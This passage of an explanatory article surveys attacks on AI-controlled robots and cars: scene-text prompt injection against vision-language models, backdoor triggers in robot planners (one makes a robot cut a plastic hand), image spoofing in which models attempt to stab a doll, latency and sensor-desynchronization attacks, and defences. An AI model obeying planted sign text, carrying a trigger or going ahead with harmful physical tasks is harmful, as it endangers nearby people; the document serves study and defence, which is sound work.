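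*PASA-KV* (2026) reports even stronger results. With its strongest patch, another arm failed all ten trials on each of three tasks. The arm was real, but the researchers added the patch digitally to the image from one of its two cameras. A real attacker would need either access to the video feed or a printed patch that works equally well.

### Text that the robot takes as an instruction

A vision-language model recognises objects in an image and also reads text. This helps a robot follow a road worker's sign, but it also lets a stranger give the robot written orders. Researchers call this prompt injection through the scene. The attacker doesn't need a connection to the robot, and people nearby may see only an odd sign.

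Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested such signs on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. They assumed that the attacker knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can try signs on the model beforehand. An automated search chose the signs' words and colours. The first three rows of the table give results for images that were not used in the search, and the last two give results for printed signs and a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its way. Each figure is the share of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

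| Task and false answer | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone picks the unsafe roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone picks the wrong car as a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car chooses an unsafe manoeuvre | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Real car drives on, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real car drives on, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

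The columns without a sign are the baseline for judging the attack. InternVL often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, and in the driving task the sign raised its rate of wrong answers by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was almost always right without a sign and usually wrong with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. In one case its written explanation included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that driving on was safe.

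The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the drone-landing task, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours fooled GPT-4o 6% of the time. A better phrase in plain colours worked 26% of the time, and the full method reached 73% on the images used in the search. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders may not understand a sign that the robot follows.

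The car tests took place inside a university building, and the success rates are based on the commands the model gave in response to photographs from the car's camera. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) mentions plans to test the signs in heavy rain and to compare them with older attacks that use visual noise.

In a larger experiment, published on 6 August 2026, four researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design placed printed sheets in view of a robot arm's camera. They tested a model from OpenAI, one from Google and an open-weight model from Alibaba over 5,670 trials. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes four kinds of text: ordinary notices, redefinitions of the task, messages that claimed to come from someone in authority, and orders that contradicted the original instruction. The models differed in how easily the text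 misled them, and some of the false-authority messages and contradictory orders had high success rates.

A robot could ignore all text, or accept instructions only from people it can identify. Burbano and colleagues think this can work in a closed setting such as a household, but not on a public street, where a self-driving car must obey a road worker it has never seen.

### Backdoors planted in training

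A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, which then works normally until a trigger appears. The Robot Report traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 demonstration in which a small pattern made a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In 2025, the BadVLA project applied the method to vision-language-action models.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) attacks a robot's task planner, a language model that turns a request into a list of steps. Many robots use a large model on a central server, which their makers adapt to a particular job by training a small set of extra parameters. MuTRAP puts a backdoor in those parameters. The attacker supplies the training data or controls the training, but does not tamper with the robot or the large model.

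The training minimises the sum of two errors:

E[L(F(P ⊕ x), y)] + E[L(F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ), y*)].

Here F is the large model, which stays unchanged, P is the set of extra parameters, x is the request and τ is the trigger. The sign ⊕ means joining inputs, L measures the error in a plan, and E is an average over the training examples. The first term rewards the correct plan y when there is no trigger, and the second rewards the attacker's plan y* when there is one. Because of the first term, ordinary tests without the trigger reveal little about the attack. In a household simulation, the planner still performed well on clean requests, and one trigger word produced the harmful plan every time.

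The physical demonstration used a mobile robot with an arm, along with a plastic knife and a plastic hand. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* reports that the researchers asked the robot to cut an apple and added a meaningless two-letter trigger to the request. The robot put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the plastic hand. The team presented the work at IROS 2026, a robotics conference. This single demonstration shows that a robot can carry out the harmful plan, but not how often the attack would succeed on physical robots.

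The attacker also needs the trigger to reach the planner, for example by speaking to the robot or getting someone else to pass on a message. Al Nahian and colleagues trained up to 20 triggers into the same parameters. This makes the backdoor harder to find, because many detection methods look for a single word with an unusually strong effect. *TrapVLA* (2026) links different text triggers to different failures. It tested a physical arm on two tasks, with 30 trials per task in each of five conditions.

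Buyers can't rule out such a backdoor by checking the large model alone. In a separate *SoK* on robots that use large general-purpose models, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish a backdoor in the model from malicious code in the robot's software packages. Both can cause the same movement, but a model backdoor requires checks on training data and model files, and malicious code on software suppliers.

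### Hiding the danger from the robot

Some models refuse harmful requests, but only if they recognise the harm. Robocurve, an American company that tests robot safety, studied this in an experiment called RoboSpoof, published in early November 2026. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each controlled two robot arms and watched the scene through three low-resolution cameras. The five tasks included stabbing a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and mixing dangerous chemicals. Arab 48 reports that each model attempted each task 12 times with original images, 12 with blurred ones and 12 with images altered to make the objects look harmless, making 900 trials in total.

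ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports that the models tried to carry out the task in 81 of 300 trials with original images (27%), 263 with blurred images (88%) and 291 with altered images (97%).

The 97% is less surprising than it sounds because the altered images made the doll look like an apple, and a kitchen robot needs to be able to put a knife in an apple. An attacker would also need to control the video feed and have someone give the instruction. The result for blurred images is more worrying. The models mostly went ahead when they couldn't see clearly what they were about to stab or pour, and a dirty lens could have the same effect as the blurring without any attacker.

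The 27% isn't a general rate of unsafe behaviour either. In September, Robocurve ran a test with unaltered images and some different tasks. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made an attempt in 158 of 160 trials on the four tasks that didn't involve the doll. Across all five tasks, Fable completed 34 of its 80 attempts and Astra completed 60 of 97.

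Models can cause such failures even without a harmful request. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in everyday situations. The smaller Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, often because it misunderstood its surroundings. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

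### How much of the effect reaches the whole machine?

Researchers have shown many of these attacks on only one model or only in simulation, which is a serious limitation. The same kind of sign beside the route fooled GPT-4o 93% of the time and InternVL 42%, so one model's result is a poor predictor of another's. GPT-4o is also old, and newer models may resist such signs better if their makers train them to. But if GPT-4o was vulnerable because it reads well, greater ability alone won't help. RoboSpoof is stronger evidence because it used five recent models and real robot arms.

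Physical tests often include only a few trials, which leaves their results uncertain. If an arm fails all ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 28%, using the 95% confidence interval in *PASA-KV*. Some robots also fail without being attacked. In one evaluation cited in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, seven models averaged 12.4% success on the easiest of four tasks and 0.5% on the hardest. Making such a robot fail is easy, so an attack that steers it to a chosen harmful action is much stronger evidence of danger than one that only makes it fail.

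Attack success usually differs most between single images and a whole drive. If an attack fools a detector in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of fooling it for 15 frames in a row (half a second at 30 frames a second) is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. Real frames are not independent, and a tracker may carry the error through frames in which the attack fails, so only testing the whole system can show whether the attack works.

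*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) simulates an attack on cars that share processed sensor data by radio. The attacker controls one of the participating cars and makes another car appear up to half a metre from its true position in each frame. Single-frame attacks succeeded 75 to 94% of the time. In attacks over whole scenarios, the errors grew through tracking and prediction, but only 25 to 50% of cases led to a forecast that placed a car dangerously close to the victim. In another simulation, where the victim reacted to what it perceived, false lane changes caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. Hiding a car that really was approaching increased the risk of collision in 40% of scenarios.

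Attacks can also succeed more often against a whole system than tests on still images suggest. In Burbano and colleagues' flight simulation, a drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign on the hazardous roof diverted it there in 92% of runs. The success rate on still images was 71 to 73%, though the scenes were different. The rate may be higher in flight because the drone can read the sign better as it gets closer, and one wrong choice of roof is enough for the attack to succeed.

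Other studies measure an attack's effect only on the detector. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians and vehicles from a roadside camera's video and filled the gaps with background from earlier frames. The attack succeeded in 94% of frames and cut detections by up to 98%. They assumed that the attacker had already broken into the roadside computer. An approaching car might then receive a message that the junction is clear, but its driver or sensors could still detect an erased pedestrian.

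### What redundancy and consistency checks achieve

A second type of sensor makes many attacks harder. If a spoofer removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still show the person. Yet Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 detection or localisation attacks on a system with sensor fusion. Many published success rates may therefore be too high for a car with several sensors. Four tests are too few to show how much protection fusion gives. Some attackers have also designed objects that fool camera and lidar together.

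The benefit also depends on how the car handles disagreement between its sensors. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to cause a false stop. If it brakes only when both report one, the reverse is true. Real fusion systems weigh the evidence more finely, but designers still have to choose whether they would rather risk a missed obstacle or a false stop.

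Consistency checks look for contradictions, such as an object that jumps between frames or appears in only one car's data. They work best against large errors. In the tests by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, existing checks caught fewer than 13% of the half-metre shifts. A digital signature wouldn't have helped because the attacker's car was a genuine participant. The researchers' own check, which focuses on objects that affect the victim's driving, caught 58 to 84% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applied to every frame at 10 frames a second, the car would average one false alarm every two seconds, so it couldn't brake for each one.

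Robot arms allow a more direct comparison, because their joint sensors measure the arm's position and a patch on the table can't change those readings. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* compares that position with where the robot appears to be in the camera image. This defence detected the attack in all 20 trials of the duck task and raised successes from 5 to 16, compared with 19 without an attack. The result covers only one task and one attack, and an attacker who knows about the check might design a patch that doesn't change the robot's apparent position.

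To prevent tampering with images after the camera has taken them, *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) proposes that trusted hardware at the sensor sign each image together with a counter, so that malicious software can neither forge an image nor replay an old one. It also explains that using several cameras helps because an attacker would have to forge matching live views for all of them. But if the system checks only one final photograph as proof that a robot has finished its job, the attacker needs to forge only that photograph. Signing at the camera could reveal that pedestrians had been erased from the roadside video, but it would not expose an attack that uses a laser or a printed patch.

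None of this stops a printed instruction, because the sign is really there and every camera shows it accurately. A backdoored planner can likewise have perfect sensor data. For these attacks, the check has to compare the proposed action with the situation. The MuTRAP team built PROTEA, which reviews each step of a plan in light of the earlier ones. Popular Science quotes one of its developers as calling it "reasonably accurate", but PROTEA is itself a language model and can make mistakes. For the robotic car, a distance sensor that blocks forward motion when something is in the way would be simpler, and no text on a sign could change its reading.

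## How can an attacker make a correct answer come too late?

A latency attack makes a model or its pipeline take longer, whether or not it also changes the machine's decision, as a printed sign or a backdoor would. One camera image of normal size can be enough if it makes the software that processes it do far more work than usual, so the attacker doesn't need the flood of messages used in an ordinary attack on a website.

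The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces most of these attacks to one mechanism. Some stage of the pipeline has more work to do when it receives more items from the stage before, so the attacker increases the number of items. These can be boxes around possible objects, objects the machine is tracking, or pieces of text.

### How extra items become extra time

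An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. In an ordinary scene, most boxes disappear in the first few rounds. An attacker wants boxes that barely overlap, so that each round deletes almost nothing. With n such boxes, the step needs

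(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

comparisons, which grows roughly with the square of n. For 100 boxes that is 4,950 comparisons, and for 1,000 boxes it is 499,500. Ten times as many boxes cost about a hundred times as much work.

Running time grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, because a GPU makes many comparisons at once and the neural network takes no longer to run. Groundswell, one of the attacks in the survey, raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000. That means up to about 36,000 times as many comparisons in the worst case, but the time per image rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. The detector also kept just 18% of its original detections, so its answer was mostly wrong as well as late. Under a gentler version of the attack, the detector kept 64% of its detections and took 24 ms per image.

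Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four published attacks on this step in the EVADE project. According to the survey, a pattern made for one detector did not work on a different version or size of the same detector. They also concluded that if the step runs on a GPU, no achievable number of boxes would make it exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 ms. On an ordinary processor, attacks on the older YOLOv5 detector could still push the time to 2 seconds. The GPU result comes from timing the step with artificial boxes, so it doesn't cover every combination of attack and hardware. Still, it is a good reason to distrust large slowdown figures reported without a description of the set-up.

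An attacker can also target the tracker, which compares each new detection with each object it is already following. With T tracks and D detections, it calculates at least T × D scores. It then looks for the best overall pairing, which in the worst case takes work proportional to the cube of the larger of T and D. A tracker with 10 tracks and 10 detections needs 100 scores. If an attacker adds 30 false detections, it needs 10 × 40 = 400. Because trackers keep following objects through gaps between sightings, the false detections can become tracks too. If all 30 do and the next frame also has 40 detections, the tracker needs 40 × 40 = 1,600 scores, and the upper limit on the pairing work is 64 times what it was before the attack.

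A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a robot's planner generates 50 tokens a second, a plan of 30 tokens takes 0.6 seconds and one of 600 tokens takes 12 seconds. Researchers have designed images that make vision-language models produce about eight times as much text as usual. There is little evidence for machines that move. Gu and colleagues found only one attack on models for such machines that demonstrably increased computing time, a backdoor that makes a driving model write long answers when its camera captures a certain kind of reflection. Other attacks make a robot freeze or halt without making its model compute for longer, so they need different defences.

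### SlowTrack and TrackFlood

SlowTrack, published in 2024, attacks the tracker by filling it with false objects. According to the survey, on average it slows the tracking stage by a factor of 453.8 and the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28.4. In a simulator running Baidu's Apollo driving software, the car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks.

In a later measurement on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, the average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, which increased tracking time from 3.27 to 139.9 ms. This increase, by a factor of about 43, is far below the original 453.8, so the result depends heavily on the hardware and software. The tracker's accuracy score also fell from 57.19 to 1.08, which an output quality check could have detected.

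SlowTrack was designed for detectors with non-maximum suppression, a step that some newer detectors omit. These newer detectors fill a fixed number of slots for every image and are trained to use only one slot per object, so their running time doesn't depend on how much is in the image. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects the whole pipeline.

They attacked three of these detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 have 8,400 slots each, and RT-DETR has 300. The images came from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives in Germany. At 30 frames a second, the pipeline had 33 ms to process each image. The attack searches for small pixel changes that raise the confidence scores of many slots above the detector's threshold. It favours false detections that are far apart, because a tracker may merge neighbouring ones into a single track. In one image,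 the number of detections rose from 7 to 40 although the picture looked unchanged.

For the main measurements, the researchers computed one fixed pattern per detector in advance and added it to images they hadn't used to compute it. The attacker's budget limits how far each colour value may move on its scale from 0 to 255. Researchers often use a budget of 8 for changes that people don't notice. A budget of 32, an eighth of the scale, is a stress test, and the changes may well be visible. The slowdowns below compare the median time per attacked image with the normal median.

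| Detector | Tracker | Slowdown at budget 8 | Deadlines missed | Slowdown at budget 32 | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37× | 0% | 5.09× | 72% |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11× | 0% | 2.19× | 78% |
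| YOLOv10 | BoT-SORT | 1.14× | 12% | 3.30× | 100% |
| YOLO26 | BoT-SORT | 1.09× | 9% | 2.18× | 100% |
| RT-DETR | BoT-SORT | 1.06× | 85% | 1.76× | 100% |

The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal throughout, so all the extra time came from the trackers. With the small budget, the pipelines that used ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as normal and missed no deadlines. With the large budget, results ranged from no missed deadlines to missing all of them. YOLO26 with ByteTrack kept meeting its deadlines because the attack could only raise its output to about 98 detections per image, compared with 238 for YOLOv10.

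BoT-SORT missed deadlines even with the small budget, but mostly not because of the attack. At a budget of 4, the attack slowed it by only about 1%, yet it missed 6 to 70% of deadlines, depending on the detector. This tracker first estimates the camera's own movement from the image, which took roughly 12 to 21 ms regardless of the number of objects and left the pipeline little time to spare even without an attack.

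Small differences between the figures mean little. The same nominal set-up of RT-DETR, ByteTrack and a budget of 8 gave slowdowns between 1.05 and 1.22 in different runs, because the patterns and images differed. Many of the false detections were classified as objects such as chairs and umbrellas. A driving system that ignores those classes would discard these detections before they reached the tracker.

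The biggest limitation of these tests is the access they assume, since the attacker knew the full model and changed the images digitally between the camera and the detector. Changing them this way in a real car would require something like a compromised camera driver. An attacker with that much control could also erase pedestrians, as in the roadside-camera attack, and might find that easier than slowing the tracker.

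Other researchers have tried more realistic attacks. One group used a projector to create false objects and reported an average delay of 2.5 seconds, with collisions in 97% of simulated runs. Another sent manipulated messages to cars that share sensor data by radio, and raised the processing time above 3 seconds per frame on a test vehicle. The survey includes no full test of a latency attack on the open road.

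TrackFlood matters most to engineers who calculate deadlines. If they measure a tracker's worst-case execution time on ordinary images, an attacker may be able to make the tracker run longer than that, which would break any timing guarantee based on the measurement. Gu and colleagues therefore want timing analysis to include hostile images.

### When does a slower stage make the machine fail?

A tenfold slowdown may be harmless in one machine and a 1.5-fold slowdown disastrous in another. The survey gives a simple model for stages that run one after another. If the attacked stage normally takes a fraction f of the pipeline's time and becomes A times slower, the whole pipeline becomes

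1 + f(A − 1)

times slower. If the pipeline normally takes a time T and has a deadline D, it misses the deadline only when

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

For example, if a pipeline takes 20 ms, including 6 ms for tracking, f is 0.3. With a 33 ms deadline, tracking must take about 3.2 times as long before the pipeline misses its deadline. Doubling the tracking time brings the total to 26 ms, which leaves 7 ms to spare, but quadrupling it brings the total to 38 ms and makes every frame late. The same formula reconciles SlowTrack's two averages if tracking normally takes about 6% of the total time, because a 453.8-fold slowdown in tracking then becomes a 28.4-fold slowdown overall.

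Many pipelines work on several frames at once, with the detector processing a new frame while the tracker handles the previous one. Slowing the tracker delays each result, but it reduces the number of results per second only once the tracker becomes the slowest stage, because the pipeline can go no faster than that stage.

Delays can also accumulate. If a frame arrives every 33 ms and takes 40 ms to process, a system that handles every frame in order falls 7 ms further behind with each one. After 30 frames, or about a second, it is 210 ms behind, which is all the time the braking car had. A system that drops old frames and processes only the newest avoids this backlog but updates less often.

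Queues on a shared server can delay other machines too. In an attack called GateDrain, altered images made local devices less certain of their answers, so the devices sent more images to a larger model in the cloud. Demand on the cloud roughly doubled. Because the simulated server was already close to capacity, the slowest 1% of other users' responses took between 2.3 and 12.8 times as long as before. A fleet of robots that sends its hard cases to one server could have the same weakness.

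Existing limits and timeouts stop a delay from growing, but they cause other losses, such as discarded data. Researchers attacked a pipeline of several models that already had limited buffers and confidence thresholds. Under attack, the pipeline could either keep all its data and slow from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second, or keep its speed and discard 96.7% of the data.

The effect of a missed deadline depends on the machine's fallback. SlowTrack's crash rate comes from one driving system in one simulator, and a car that stops when its perception is late might not have crashed. However, an attacker could then stop the car at will, which can also be dangerous.

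### Work budgets and the detections they discard

Engineers can limit these attacks without having to recognise them. A work budget caps the number of items that enter a computationally heavy stage. If a tracker accepts at most K detections per frame, no image can make it compare more than T × K pairs.

A limit has to apply before the stage that takes the most computing time. A widely used YOLO software package lets developers limit the number of boxes that leave non-maximum suppression. In the EVADE tests, lowering this limit from 300 to 10 left only 6 to 8 boxes per attacked image. But the software had already compared all the candidates by then, so the setting reduces the tracker's work but not the time spent on suppression. A language model does one step of work for each token it produces, so limiting the length of its answer also limits most of the computing time.

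A limit on detections per frame doesn't stop false tracks from building up over many frames. If a tracker accepts 10 detections per frame and remembers lost objects for 30 frames, it can collect about 300 false tracks. SlowTrack still worked on a pipeline that capped detections at 500 per frame.

TrackShield, a defence by the TrackFlood team, therefore works inside the tracker. It limits how many tracks and detections enter each matching step, and it deletes tracks that are probably false. The survey reports that against SlowTrack on the Jetson, the limits alone cut tracking time from 139.9 to 12.6 ms, and the full defence cut it to 6.3 ms. With a 50 ms deadline, the miss rate fell from 100% to 0.7%, and the defence took about 1 ms per frame.

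TrackShield did not restore the tracker's accuracy, so the car would get an inaccurate answer on time. It also protects only the matching step. In a test with a tracker that compares the appearance of objects, the attacked tracking stage took 10.94 seconds, and 10.85 of those seconds went to the appearance comparison, which runs before matching.

For TrackFlood, Gu and colleagues tried a simpler limit between detector and tracker, which admits the K most confident detections. They tested it with ByteTrack at the small attack budget:

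| Detector | Limit K | Detections kept in normal images | Slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

RT-DETR normally reports about 23 objects per image in these scenes, so a limit of 10 discards more than half of its output even when nobody is attacking. Losing that many detections is much worse than an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. The reason to set a limit is the stronger attacks, but the researchers didn't measure its effect on them. A higher limit, such as 40, seems more sensible because it would discard almost nothing in normal traffic and would still cut a flood of 200 detections to 40.

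The limit discards the detections with the lowest confidence, which will often be those of people who are far away or half hidden. An attacker who knows the limit could also try to create false detections with higher confidence than real ones. The pipeline would then stay on time but discard detections of real pedestrians. A designer could exempt pedestrians from the limit, but the attacker could respond by creating false pedestrians.

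Some alternatives discard less. Training a detector on attacked images raised its speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a small Jetson computer. Compressing or smoothing images can remove an attacker's pattern, but in the GateDrain study, attackers who planned for this defeated all 12 methods tested. A fixed limit still caps the number of items when the attacker knows about it, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of those that get through.

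### Old data that passes for new

An attacker can also delay the input instead of the computation. Sensor fusion is vulnerable to this because the camera and the lidar don't take their measurements at exactly the same moment. The fusion software pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest, if the gap is below a set tolerance. If an attacker makes an old scan appear current, the software combines measurements from two different moments as if they were taken together.

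In the simplest attack, someone on the car's internal network delays the packets from one sensor. A digital signature doesn't reveal the delay, because the data is genuine and unchanged, but timestamps do as long as the clocks are right. To avoid detection, the attacker then has to disturb the clocks, alter the timestamps or resend old data with new ones.

In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, presented at the real-time conference ECRTS in 2025, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues measured how much delayed sensor data harms detection. They ran four detection algorithms on four recorded KITTI scenes and delayed one sensor at a time. The figures below give recall, the share of real vehicles that the algorithm found, for a car turning left past parked vehicles at about 30 km/h. A detection counted only if the volume shared by the predicted and true 3D boxes was more than half of the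 volume they covered together.

| Algorithm | How it combines the sensors | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | Lidar 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | Merges the raw data | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| EPNet | Merges partly processed features | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| CLOCs | Merges finished detections | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Frustum ConvNet | Uses the camera to select lidar points | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

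A recall of 0.02 exaggerates the effect of the delay, because the scoring rule can count a misplaced box as a miss. If the predicted box for a parked car 4.2 m long is shifted along the car's length by a distance s, the overlap score is (4.2 − s)/(4.2 + s), which falls to one half when s reaches 1.4 m. At 30 km/h the moving car covers 1.7 m in 200 ms. A detector that finds every parked car, but places each one where it was 200 ms ago relative to the moving car, can therefore score almost zero. An error of 1.7 m is still serious for a car that is about to pass another one closely.

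CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet failed badly whichever sensor was late. They first process each sensor's data separately and then need the results to agree, so an old camera image can rule out a correct lidar detection. VirConv-L was much more robust, which Finkenzeller and colleagues attribute to its having access to the raw data from both sensors. That explanation is plausible, but they tested only one algorithm of each type, and VirConv-L is three to four years newer than the others.

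Longer delays usually did more harm, with some odd exceptions. In the motorway scene, EPNet's recall fell to 0.55 with a camera delay of 400 ms but recovered to 0.79 at 1,600 ms. This can happen because another vehicle arrives where an earlier one was. The algorithm then finds an object in both the old and the new data and cannot distinguish the two cars.

### DejaVu, and why late lidar data does more harm

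The shortest delay in the ECRTS study was 200 ms. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) also tested shorter delays, using an attack called DejaVu. Part of the data came from KITTI, which has about 10 lidar scans a second, so a one-frame delay there is roughly 100 ms. The study measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

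On KITTI, delaying the lidar by one frame cut the MVXNet detector's score for cars from 84.1 to 9.7, a drop of 88.5%. Its score fell from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians and from 73.2 to 32.9 for cyclists. Delaying the camera by up to five frames made almost no difference. Another test ran BEVFusion, a newer detector that Autoware uses, on nuScenes, a second set of recordings with different frame rates. Its score for cars fell by 65.6% when the lidar was one frame late and by 7.4% when the camera was.

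The likely reason is that a detector takes an object's position and size mainly from lidar, which measures distance directly, so old lidar data puts the object in the wrong place. The camera adds colour and texture, which help to identify the object and change little over such short delays. Detection of cars probably worsens more than detection of pedestrians because cars move further between frames.

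Tracking reversed the pattern. The study's tracker, tested on KITTI, relied on the camera to recognise the same car from one frame to the next, and delaying the camera by three frames cut its accuracy score by 73%. When the researchers delayed both sensors by five frames, the score fell by only 1.4%. The two streams still agreed, so the tracker worked normally, but its results described the scene as it was half a second earlier. The accuracy score barely reflects this kind of failure.

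Shahriar and colleagues also showed that an attacker can produce such delays on real network hardware. Their test network had four small computers, which acted as a camera, a lidar, a fusion unit and an intruder. The intruder took over as the network's reference clock and disturbed its timing, without altering any sensor data. The fusion unit then paired camera images with lidar scans taken at different moments.

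In a separate simulation with Autoware, the attacker replayed old lidar scans with fresh timestamps. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

Nobody has tried DejaVu on a real car. The attacker needs access to the internal network and detailed knowledge of it, and real networks have irregular delays that could make precise timing harder. Even so, the attacker needs less than in TrackFlood, because DejaVu works without knowledge of the neural network and without altering the sensor data.

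### Checking whether two sensors show the same moment

Better timestamps are the most direct protection. Signed counters, like those proposed for camera images, would expose a replayed scan, and the car can compare several independent clocks. Software can also compare what the sensors detect. If the camera shows a lorry entering a junction and the lidar doesn't, one of them may be out of date.

AION, described in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026), automates this check. It uses a small network trained to turn each camera image and each lidar scan into a list of 256 numbers. Data from the same moment should produce similar lists, and data from distant moments different ones. During training, the penalty for a wrong match grows with the time between the image and the scan, because neighbouring frames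 look alike.

While the car drives, AION arranges the similarities between recent images and scans in a table. If the sensors are synchronized, the highest values lie on the diagonal, which pairs the first image with the first scan, the second with the second, and so on. A method called dynamic time warping finds the path through the table with the highest total similarity. When one sensor is late, the path leaves the diagonal or its total drops, and the alarm score rises.

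The researchers tested AION against seven patterns of delay, including frozen frames, random jitter and slow drift, on two driving datasets. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sequence gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and AION averaged 0.95 when the attack affected only the camera or only the lidar. AION took 3.26 ms on an older desktop GPU and its processor, or 3 to 7% of the time available per frame, and it can run alongside the detector.

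An average of 0.95 is good, but it doesn't show how often AION would raise a false alarm on the road, which depends on the threshold the designer sets. AION also only detects the problem, so the car still has to decide how to respond, for example by trusting the late sensor less or slowing down.

AION did worst when the attacker froze both sensors at once. The area under the curve fell to 0.13 on one data set and 0.10 on the other, far worse than chance. Two frozen streams match each other perfectly, so AION scored the attack as more normal than ordinary driving. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because a car waiting at a red light on an empty street produces the same pattern. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding motion sensors and data from the car's internal network, which could show that the wheels are turning while the camera and lidar show no movement.

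## Does securing the machine make it miss deadlines?

AION can run alongside the detector, but many other security measures share a processor core with the tasks they protect. While the core checks a message, another task has to wait. Engineers can calculate in advance whether the wait will make that task miss its deadline, which sometimes happens even though the processor is idle some of the time.

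### How a 1 ms check adds 3 ms

On many control computers, each task has a fixed priority and interrupts any task with a lower one. Sain, Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard formula for a task's longest possible response time R on a single core:

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ.

Here C is the task's own worst-case execution time. The sum covers every higher-priority task, each with its own period Tⱼ and worst-case execution time Cⱼ. The brackets mean "round up", so ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ is the largest number of runs of the higher-priority task that can delay this one. R appears on both sides because a longer response leaves room for more interruptions, which make it longer still. To solve the formula, an engineer starts with R = C, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new R, and repeats until R stops changing or passes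 the deadline.

Suppose a control task takes 1 ms every 5 ms. A lower-priority perception task takes 4 ms every 7 ms and must finish within those 7 ms. The calculation of its worst-case response time, R, starts with the 4 ms it needs to run. The control task interrupts it once in that time, which raises R to 4 + 1 = 5 ms. The control task still interrupts only once in 5 ms, so R stays at 5 ms and the perception task has 2 ms to spare.

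Now the designer adds a 1 ms message check to every run of the control task. The first step gives 4 + 2 = 6 ms. This is longer than the control task's period, so a second control run adds to the delay, and the next step gives 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 ms. The calculation settles at 8 ms, which is 1 ms past the deadline. Of the 3 ms increase, 1 ms comes from the check in the first control run. The other 2 ms come from the second control run, which previously started too late to add any delay.

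| Check in each control run | Perception response time | Processor busy | Deadline of 7 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 ms | 77% | Met |
| 0.1 ms | 6.2 ms | 79% | Met |
| 0.5 ms | 7.0 ms | 87% | Just met |
| 0.6 ms | 7.2 ms | 89% | Missed |
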